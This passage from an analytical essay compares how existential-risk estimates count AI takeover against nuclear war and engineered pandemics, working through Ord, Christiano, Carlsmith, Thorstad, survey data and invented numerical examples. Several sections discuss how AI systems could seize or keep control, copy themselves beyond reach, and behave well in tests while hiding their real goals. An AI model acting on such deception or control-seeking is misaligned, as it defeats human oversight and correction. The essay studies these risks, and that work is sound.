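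The study also gives no probability. Vermeer's team was sceptical that forecasts of AI extinction were useful for policy, so the findings don't provide a value of x for AI. They do make it harder to assume that x is close to 1 whenever an AI system turns against people.

### Surviving without control

Like Ord, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano allows that a takeover might leave people alive, and he has given separate estimates for mass death and for a ruined future (Christiano 2023). The table breaks down his estimate of the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

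| What goes wrong | Chance | Chance that it kills most people |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| Something else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | Not included |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

The takeover figure combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that their successors do so later. Half of the takeovers kill most people. Overall, 26 of the 46 percentage points come from futures in which most people are still alive. The other 20 points might also include survivors, because Christiano counts any event that kills more than half of humanity.

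Christiano warned readers not to put much weight on these estimates. He said that the percentages had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. A commenter on the post put the chance of takeover at 24% and thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of those cases. These numbers are close to Christiano's, but the commenter suspected that the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such estimates are.

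Christiano thinks the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover and similar failures, because nothing outside the system would correct them. Governments and other institutions can respond to an ordinary disaster, but after a takeover, AI systems would control those institutions.

People could lose control while remaining numerous, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way to get their influence back. To have influence, people would need to be able to challenge important decisions and change the arrangements, but not to supervise every machine. Carlsmith compares people in this position with chimpanzees, which have no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world.

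Losing control to AI might not count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which Carlsmith broadly follows, if the AI systems built a very good future on their own initiative. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead a system to discover and pursue the right goals, as some people hope. He gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He takes other possibilities more seriously, including that the systems might be conscious and happy, or might partly share human values. He also thinks that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, as long as people chose it and understood the choice.

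### Losing control gradually

People might also lose control gradually, without a takeover, by handing it over. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how governments, companies and individuals could delegate one decision after another to AI systems because the systems were faster, cheaper or more reliable. Each delegation might make sense, but together they could weaken the institutions people use to question and reverse decisions. Officials might keep their formal authority long after losing any real influence.

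Gradual loss of control wouldn't require the systems to seek power, so a critic who shows that AI wouldn't try to seize control hasn't ruled it out. The argument that the loss would be permanent also changes. A hostile system would block recovery deliberately, whereas after gradual delegation people might be unable to recover because they no longer understood the systems they relied on or couldn't live without them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence and delegation aren't enough by themselves. People often delegate decisions and keep the ability to take them back.

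They include this route by splitting existential risk from AI into two parts:

p × (1 − Q) + g

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and g is the chance that one of those outcomes happens without such a catastrophe. If p were 10%, Q were 80% and g were 3%, the total chance of these outcomes would be 5%. An estimate that counted only catastrophes would give 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers on any of these terms, and their framework provides no way to measure g. In that framework, leaving out gradual disempowerment means assuming that its probability is zero.

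### Whether AI would want power without limit

The persistence argument depends on AI systems wanting power and never having enough reason to give it up. Many writers expect this because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usefulness of power isn't enough to establish this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Most people want some money and influence, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks the argument requires AI systems that would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and that nobody has shown they would.

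Misalignment alone doesn't guarantee that an AI system would disempower humanity. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. According to Thorstad, a dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed any concern for people. The known failures of AI training are much milder. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

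Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test cancer treatments. He told GPT-4o, a language model he described as far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. The reply was that it wouldn't, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad argues that systems with this much understanding of morality are unlikely to misread an instruction so disastrously.

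The answer is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a powerful system would do. Carlsmith had argued that a capable system would know how people wanted it to behave in tests, whatever its real objectives, and that one trying to get deployed would have reason to behave that way. Training it not to lie might only teach it to avoid lies that people could detect.

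Thorstad claims that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it won't happen. His objection is serious for anyone who is nearly certain of a takeover, but less so for Carlsmith, whose estimates (about 5%, later more than 10%) don't require proof of any step. It applies to the size of a takeover as well as its likelihood. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment. A system with moderate ambitions might take over some institutions and leave people with real influence over the rest, which would be bad but might be reversible.

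### Whether people could take control back

People would have their best chance of regaining control before AI systems had secured their position. Carlsmith calls this correction. A laboratory that noticed an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut it down, but correction would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith expects that people would catch many attempts, and that frightening incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. Countries built fewer nuclear power plants after several accidents, and have largely avoided human cloning.

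He doubts that this would always be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour that alarmed people without fixing the goals behind it. More capable systems would make fewer obvious mistakes, which could look like progress on safety. Some systems might behave well for years and then seize power when other misaligned systems had caused enough disruption. Companies and governments that knew the dangers might keep using the systems because their rivals did.

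After an AI takeover, people's chances of surviving and regaining control would depend on whether the AI systems still needed them. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system would need computers, money, machinery and labour, that chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that the world's infrastructure mainly suits human users. If the systems relied on people to run power stations and factories, they would have a reason to keep those workers alive, and the workers would have some bargaining power because they could strike or sabotage the equipment. Robots that could do the same work would remove both that reason and that bargaining power. Recovery would therefore be most likely soon after a takeover by fairly weak systems, although Greenblatt expects weak systems to kill more people while taking power.

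AI systems would probably have a greater advantage in an open conflict with humans than either side has in a conflict between countries. Carlsmith notes that threats of retaliation may not work against an opponent with no known location. AI systems could keep backup copies of themselves, and germs that killed people wouldn't affect them.

Rival AI systems might end one system's rule, but that wouldn't necessarily help people. Competition among humans doesn't make Carlsmith's chimpanzees any better off. If most of the powerful systems were misaligned, the winner of a contest between them would probably be misaligned too. Competition could even make extinction more likely, since Greenblatt gives it as one reason AI systems might destroy the conditions people need to live. People would benefit mainly if they had aligned AI systems on their side, or if the rivals needed human allies.

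People might also compromise with a misaligned system. Carlsmith imagines that they can't remove it, or could do so only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, so they might agree to share power with it or confine it to some part of the economy. He doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of opportunities to get it.

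Sienicki and Sienicki's main contribution is to ask what would show that a loss of control was permanent. They argue that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date is enough. Someone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. People could have almost no influence for a time and still have a good chance of regaining it.

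If people under AI rule had a 1 in 10,000 chance of regaining control each year, they would have about a 10% chance of doing so within 1,000 years, a 63% chance within 10,000 years, and better than a 99.9% chance within 100,000 years, provided that they survived that long. Such a takeover would be terrible for hundreds of generations, but it probably wouldn't be permanent.

AI rulers might get better at preventing revolts, however. If the yearly chance of people regaining control began at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, the chance that they would ever succeed would be only about 18%. Their chances would be better at first than in the previous example, but much worse overall. The persistence argument is strongest if the systems can keep tightening their control, because more time would then add little to the survivors' chances.

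Nobody has evidence about how the yearly chance of survivors regaining control would change over time. AI systems could copy themselves and repair mistakes, but over thousands of years they might also split into factions, change their goals or fail unexpectedly. The claim that AI rule would last for a billion years depends on none of these changes ever benefiting people.

A takeover could still count as an existential catastrophe if recovery was unlikely but possible. Under the expected-value definitions discussed earlier, the share of humanity's potential that a takeover destroys is roughly

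(1 − q) × (1 − v)

where q is the chance that people eventually regain control and recover their full potential, and v is how good the future would be under AI rule, as a share of that potential. If q were 18% and v were zero, the takeover would destroy 82% of the potential. That is enough to count if the threshold is a loss of half, but not if it is 90%. If the AI systems created a future worth a quarter as much as one under human control, the loss would be about 62%. Greenblatt and Christiano's estimates of how many people would die supply neither q nor v.

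## Whether the same test is applied to every hazard

Ord estimates that misaligned AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That ratio is meaningful only if both estimates use the same definition. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, whatever the hazard. But people who quote his figure for AI may compare it with someone else's figure for extinction by nuclear war. Even within one set of estimates, an author can apply the definition more strictly to one hazard than to another.

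### An invented war and an invented takeover

Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that either kills everyone or ends civilization. One such war in a thousand kills everyone. The other 999 leave survivors, whose descendants rebuild 98% of the time, and none leads to a lasting tyranny. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an AI takeover. In 30% of takeovers everyone dies, in 60% people survive but never regain control, and in the remaining 10% they regain control.

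In the formula, the war has x = 0.1%, c = 99.9%, r = 98% and d = 0. The takeover has x = 30%, c = 0 and d = 60%. The table shows what each hazard contributes under different rules.

| What counts | Nuclear war | AI takeover | AI ÷ nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Any permanent loss | 0.21% | 9% | 43 |
| Any collapse or takeover, even if people recover | 10% | 10% | 1 |
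| Extinction for the war, permanent loss for AI | 0.01% | 9% | 900 |

If only extinction counts, the risk from an AI takeover is 300 times the risk from war. Counting every permanent loss triples the risk from AI and multiplies the risk from war by 21, to 0.21%. Nearly all of that 0.21% comes from cases in which survivors never rebuild, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed 2% chance that they fail.

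The hazards get the same estimate if any collapse or takeover counts, because the example gives them the same chance of happening. The differences under the other rules all come from forecasts of what happens afterwards.

The last row puts AI 900 times ahead by counting extinction for the war but permanent loss for the takeover, and no single test applied to both would give that ratio. Counting permanent loss for the war and extinction for AI gives a ratio of only 14. Someone could get either ratio from accurate figures by using estimates of different outcomes for the two hazards.

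### Different outcomes under one label

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction with disempowerment, so its results are easy to mistake for estimates of extinction alone. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

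Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment would give the same answer as someone who thought the reverse, so the survey can't supply a value for x or d. It suits a budget of permanent losses fairly well, since the words "similarly permanent and severe" exclude a takeover that people reverse. But the paper's section heading is "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the caption to the results also mentions only extinction. A reader who skipped the question itself could easily record the 5% as an estimate of extinction alone.

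Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among several outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Because the medians were close, the researchers suggested that most of this probability was for extinction or similar disempowerment. That is plausible, but the answers still don't separate extinction from disempowerment.

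Other researchers have reused the joint question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put it to 241 AI models from 33 developers. "Existential risk" is a better label for this outcome than "extinction", although it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would count as disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, about three times the researchers' mean. But the organizers added a condition about "unimpeded" AI and asked people to choose a range instead of a number, and the audience chose to attend. Even estimates of the same outcome may therefore not be comparable.

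Labels are also a problem for informal estimates. People in AI often quote a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list of these as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, including 50% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. But a footnote in the paper quotes a definition of p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", a broader category than extinction.

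In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls Ord's 1 in 10 for AI a likelihood of extinction. He had explained that he would discuss only existential risks related to extinction, so he could use the two terms interchangeably. That works for his own argument, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh also remarks that Ord's 1 in 6 is similar to the 19% in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey of conference participants. The 19% was for extinction alone, so the participants were considerably more pessimistic than Ord.

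In *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a write-up of a seminar Ord gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lacey reports his total as a one-sixth chance of human extinction, and his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war as the chance that a war and the resulting famine could end humanity. Ord worries more about effects that the models leave out, so famine isn't the main source of that number. The web page for his interview with Wiblin and colleagues lists his estimate of "unaligned AI causing human extinction" among its topics, but in the interview he says he isn't claiming that AI is an extinction risk.

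Reading Ord's whole table as a table of extinction risks probably overstates the risk from nuclear war much more than the risk from AI. If Ord's AI figure consisted entirely of takeovers, Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction would reduce it to 2.5%. Oman's estimate of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction after a full-scale nuclear war, combined with Ord's 5% chance of such a war, gives at most 0.0005%. AI would then be at least 5,000 times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, whereas Ord's AI figure is 100 times his nuclear figure. Greenblatt's and Oman's figures are both guesses.

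### Aird's database

Aird's collection of estimates is the easiest place to find numbers for several hazards at once, and therefore to mix them up. According to *Key concepts*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Aird combined studies from a literature review, which three researchers compiled between 2017 and 2020, with estimates from elsewhere. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post announcing the collection, he says that it covers existential risk "or similarly extreme outcomes".

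Several of the nuclear entries are estimates of how much of humanity's future potential the danger of nuclear war takes away, rather than probabilities of an event. Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours and Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, made such estimates. Anders Sandberg adapted Denkenberger's model and got a lower figure. The table lists these beside entries for extinction and existential catastrophe.

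| Estimator | What the figure measures | Figure for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Chance of extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Chance of extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| McIntyre, 2016 | Share of future potential lost, probably over 100 or 200 years | 0.6–6% |
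| Denkenberger, 2018 | Share of far-future potential lost per year | 0.29% |
| Sandberg, 2018 | Share of far-future potential lost per year | 0.051% |

Denkenberger's 0.29% is an annual figure, while Ord's 0.1% covers a century. At Denkenberger's rate, the loss over a century would be about 25%, some 250 times Ord's estimate. Sandberg's figure would give about 5% over the same period. Denkenberger based the effects of a war on a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself, so the gap may reflect the evidence as much as the definitions.

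A measure of lost potential has an advantage over a yes-or-no count because it can give partial weight to a partial loss. The AI section of the database also contains such a measure, Christiano's 2019 guess that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Readers could reasonably compare that with McIntyre's range if they allowed for the different periods, but comparing it with the conference's 1% for nuclear extinction would repeat the mistake in the last row of the invented example.

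In one copy of the 2020 version, someone has converted eight estimates of total risk to a one-century period and averaged them, getting 18.2%. The estimates are for different outcomes, including extinction (Leslie), existential catastrophe (Ord) and the end of present civilization (Rees). Rees's estimate becomes 51%, and leaving it out lowers the mean to 13.5%.

Aird describes what each person was estimating and tells readers to check the original sources. He warns on the front sheet of a version updated in May 2023 that most estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing". He also suspects that they aren't very independent, since many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers. Agreement between entries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even when they estimate the same outcome.

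### Loss of control after a nuclear war

Ord uses one definition throughout, but it is less clear whether he applies it equally to every hazard. His AI row includes futures in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control. A nuclear war could also lead to a permanent loss of control. The surviving governments might impose emergency rule, one of them might conquer the others while they were weak, and its leaders might then keep power through surveillance and indoctrination. If the regime could never fall, this would be an existential catastrophe, but it isn't clear whether Ord's nuclear row includes it.

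Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 2% in his nuclear estimate is the chance that a full-scale war would be "the end of human potential", which should include a permanent tyranny. But when Koehler called the same 2% the chance of extinction, Ord agreed, and only later explained that unrecoverable collapse also counts. They discussed nuclear winter, fallout, New Zealand and rebuilding, but not dictatorship. Ord mentioned the argument that a rebuilt industrial world might have different values, but said he doesn't rely on it.

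A post-war dictatorship could also count among the "dystopian scenarios" in Ord's estimate for other human-made risks, which is 1 in 50. Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that only five kinds of risk share this estimate, so at least one must be much more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. He guesses that dystopia might be one. If a twentieth of the 1 in 50 came from dictatorships that grew out of nuclear wars, moving that share to the nuclear estimate would double it to 0.2%. If a quarter did, the nuclear estimate would be 0.6%, and AI would be about 17 times as great a risk instead of 100 times.

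This shows that the ranking depends on which row Ord puts the dictatorships in, as well as on the facts. He hasn't necessarily left anything out, since his total would be the same whichever row he chose, and his separate estimate for war between great powers is meant to capture harm that passes through other hazards.

There is also good reason to expect permanent tyranny less often after a war than after an AI takeover, because a takeover is already a loss of control. After a war, somebody would still have to win the struggle for power, extend it across the world and then prevent every later revolt. But even a small chance would matter. In the invented example, if 1% of the rebuilt civilizations became permanent dictatorships, the risk from war would rise from 0.21% to 0.31%. At 5%, it would rise to 0.70%, and AI would be 13 times as great a risk as war instead of 43 times.

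Ord also treats pandemics and AI differently, in a way that is consistent with his definition of existential catastrophe. To kill everyone, a disease has to reach people in remote places and on submarines, but Ord doesn't require an AI system to reach them, or to kill anyone. A pandemic that left a thousand islanders alive might not count, because they would be free to rebuild, while an AI that left eight billion people alive would count if they were no longer free to govern themselves. This would be inconsistent only for somebody who claimed to be counting extinctions.

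### How closely each argument examines permanence

Ord uses different kinds of evidence to assess permanence for nuclear war and AI. For nuclear war, he considers where civilization would survive and whether it would recover. He told Wiblin and colleagues that civilization had arisen independently more than five times, so he found it hard to believe that it had only a 10% chance of returning. His estimate for AI has no separate step for regaining control. His main reason for the 20% chance of losing control was that people working on alignment find it very difficult. That difficulty is a reason to expect a loss of control, but not to expect that the loss would be permanent.

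Part of the reply is that the 20% already excludes temporary losses, because Ord defines it as the chance that humanity loses its "whole potential". A single number can include a judgment about permanence without showing it. Ord also compares humanity's position with that of orangutans and blackbirds, whose future depends on a more capable species. No such animal has taken control from humans. The comparison makes a lasting loss of control easier to believe, but humans, unlike these animals, have had control and could keep written records of how they lost it.

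Other writers do treat permanence as a separate claim. Carlsmith makes it a step of its own, based on the premises in the previous section about how AI systems could keep control. Nobody has tested those premises. The evidence on recovery from collapse is also weak, but it at least includes societies that collapsed and people who farmed, forged and built again.

The next table changes the invented example so that survivors of a war and survivors of a takeover have the same chance of recovery. The chances of extinction remain 0.1% for the war and 30% for the takeover.

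| Chance that survivors recover | Nuclear war | AI takeover | AI ÷ nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 3.0% | 150 |
| 98% | 0.21% | 3.1% | 15 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.3% | About 1 |

The original example assumed that survivors would recover from 98% of wars but regain control after only one in seven of the takeovers they lived through. If the 98% figure is used for both, the ratio falls from 43 to 15. So about two-thirds of the gap came from assuming that a takeover is harder to reverse, and that assumption needs to be justified.

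The table also gives a reason to spend more effort on recovery from war. Raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 99.9%, roughly the range of disagreement Ord found, cuts war's contribution to the risk by a factor of 450 but AI's by only a factor of three. AI's contribution changes less because the example assumes that 30% of takeovers kill everyone, which rules out recovery.

This defence is much weaker for somebody who expects a takeover to leave people alive. If takeovers killed everyone as rarely as wars did, the two columns would be identical, and the AI estimate would depend just as heavily on the chance of recovery. Ord thinks an AI might well keep people around, so he needs the argument for permanence more than Yudkowsky and Soares do. On his figures, though, the conclusion could hold despite considerable doubt about permanence. If none of the catastrophes in his AI row killed everyone,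 people would have to regain control after 99% of them to reduce his 1 in 10 estimate to his estimate for nuclear war.

### Room for unknown mechanisms

Ord gave an estimate for climate change even though he knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or irrevocable collapse. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had hoped to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away. A paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause one, but he couldn't fully rule out a related effect that might add 40 °C. In models of up to about 20 °C of warming, he still found large habitable areas.

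He nevertheless put the risk at 1 in 1,000, mainly, he said, because the models may not be good enough. People are changing the climate in ways that may have no precedent, and he thought humanity would look foolish if this killed everyone after scientists had checked only the routes to extinction they could think of.

He makes the same allowance for nuclear war, where he is mainly concerned with the "residual" risk outside the models. The two rows have the same value, but the allowance isn't necessarily the same size. Warming is already happening, so P for climate change is close to 1 and the chance that it ends humanity's potential is about 0.1%. For a full-scale nuclear war, that chance is 2%, or 20 times higher. Counting only extreme warming would narrow the gap. If extreme warming had a 1 in 20 chance of happening, a figure Ord used in the interview only as an illustration, the chance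 that it ended humanity's potential would also be 2%.

For AI, Ord starts with a chance of losing control somewhere between 5% and 95% and asks what evidence would push it towards either end, rather than starting from a low number and adding something for doubt. A critic could object that not knowing how climate change would destroy civilization leads to an estimate of 0.1%, while not knowing what advanced AI will be like leads to 20%. Ord rejects the idea that a radical claim should start near zero until somebody proves it, which he calls a useful convention in science but not a realistic way to form beliefs.

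Koehler objected that if uncertainty is a reason for worry, people should worry most about whatever they know least about. Ord agreed that there has to be some positive reason to expect harm. For AI, he cited humanity's rise to power through intelligence and the argument that goal-directed systems would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Without these, he said, he would be "a lot less concerned". He also said he would worry much less about systems that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into agents.

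There is a reason to treat AI and climate change differently, since AI has a proposed mechanism and climate change doesn't. Thorstad disputes how much probability that mechanism deserves because he thinks the arguments for it are incomplete. Anyone persuaded by him should treat AI more like Ord treats climate change, with a modest allowance for being wrong.

Unknown mechanisms also affect large and small estimates differently. If the known routes to extinction add up to almost nothing, an undiscovered effect can only raise the estimate. An estimate of 20% could be wrong in either direction, since there might be undiscovered reasons why AI systems would be easy to control or why people would recover easily. Ord says that a little evidence could change the large, uncertain estimates most. Raising the AI estimate to allow for unknown dangers, without lowering it for unknown safeguards, would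 count the uncertainty twice.

A low estimate that makes no allowance for uncertainty raises the opposite problem. Oman's figure for extinction after a nuclear war is based on climate models and human history. Anyone who compares it with Ord's figure for AI is setting the known effects of nuclear war against a judgment that includes a great deal of doubt about AI.

Humanity's track record puts a useful limit on unknown risk only for natural hazards. Ord derives a low upper limit on extinction risk from 2,000 centuries of human survival. But cities, writing and law are only about 50 centuries old, and he says the same reasoning would allow a risk to civilization of 2% per century. For the two centuries or so of industry, it would allow 50%. Nuclear weapons and AI have even shorter histories.

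Hazards that nobody has thought of have their own row, at 1 in 30. Ord puts it that high because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict today's greatest risks. Asked why it wasn't higher, he said he was perhaps less able to defend the estimate against that objection. This row includes undiscovered weapons, but undiscovered effects of nuclear weapons belong in the nuclear row. It is reasonable for the estimate here to be larger than the nuclear one, since it covers every technology that people might invent in a century, but nobody can check whether it should be 33 times larger.

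### A war or pandemic started by AI

The last source of inconsistency is a catastrophe that involves more than one hazard. If a misaligned AI designed a virus that killed everyone, the event would be an engineered pandemic if classified by weapon and an AI catastrophe if classified by cause. *Extinction of the human species* lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe, of which only the third is plainly about misaligned AI: people use AI to fight more destructive wars or it helps a conflict escalate; it speeds up dangerous sciences such as biotechnology; or people lose control of it.

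*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI catastrophe, including one in which a system does its job as intended but makes nuclear strategy less stable. Aird, its author, couldn't tell which of the five Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes. He thought it might cover all of them, cover some with the rest negligible, or leave out some that matter. In the last case, Ord's table understates the risk from AI, unless its rows for war and disease already include the missing catastrophes.

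Survey questions can't easily settle this either. Grace and colleagues put their first question, about AI advances in general, to one random group. They asked another group, half as large, specifically about "human inability to control" advanced AI. The second question should exclude some catastrophes that the first allows, such as a deliberate attack with an AI-designed virus, so its estimates should be no higher. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Since the groups were random, the wording probably made loss of control more vivid. In another part of the survey, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Both scenarios would be hard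 to place in Ord's table.

The choice of rule can change the ranking even when the facts stay the same. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe without using disease, people have a 1% chance of causing one with an engineered disease, and AI has a 2% chance of causing one with an engineered disease. These three outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the total is 8%.

| Rule | AI | Engineered disease | Sum of the rows |
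|---|---|---|---|
| Count by weapon | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Count by who or what started it | 7% | 1% | 8% |
| Count in both rows | 7% | 3% | 10% |

The risk from AI is less than twice the risk from disease under one rule and seven times as great under another. Either rule is defensible if the author states it and applies it to every row. Counting the same risk in both rows is also defensible, but then nobody should add the rows together.

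Someone deciding what to work on might do better to ask how far the total would fall if a hazard disappeared, which is how Ord measures risk factors. In this example, removing misaligned AI would cut the total by 7 percentage points. Removing engineered disease would cut it by up to 3 points, but by only 1 if an AI that couldn't use a virus would have used something else.

The forecast of a catastrophe's aftermath has to match what happened, whichever row the catastrophe goes in. If a faulty AI warning system caused a nuclear war, the survivors would face the same cold and hunger as after any other nuclear war, and no hostile system would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. If the chance of such an accident is 1%, then with Ord's 2% for the aftermath of a full-scale war, it adds 0.02 percentage points to existential risk. An author who filed it under AI and applied the 90% chance of permanent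 loss from the invented takeover example would get 0.9, which is 45 times too high. But if the system had started the war in order to take over, it would still be there afterwards, and the 2% would be far too low.
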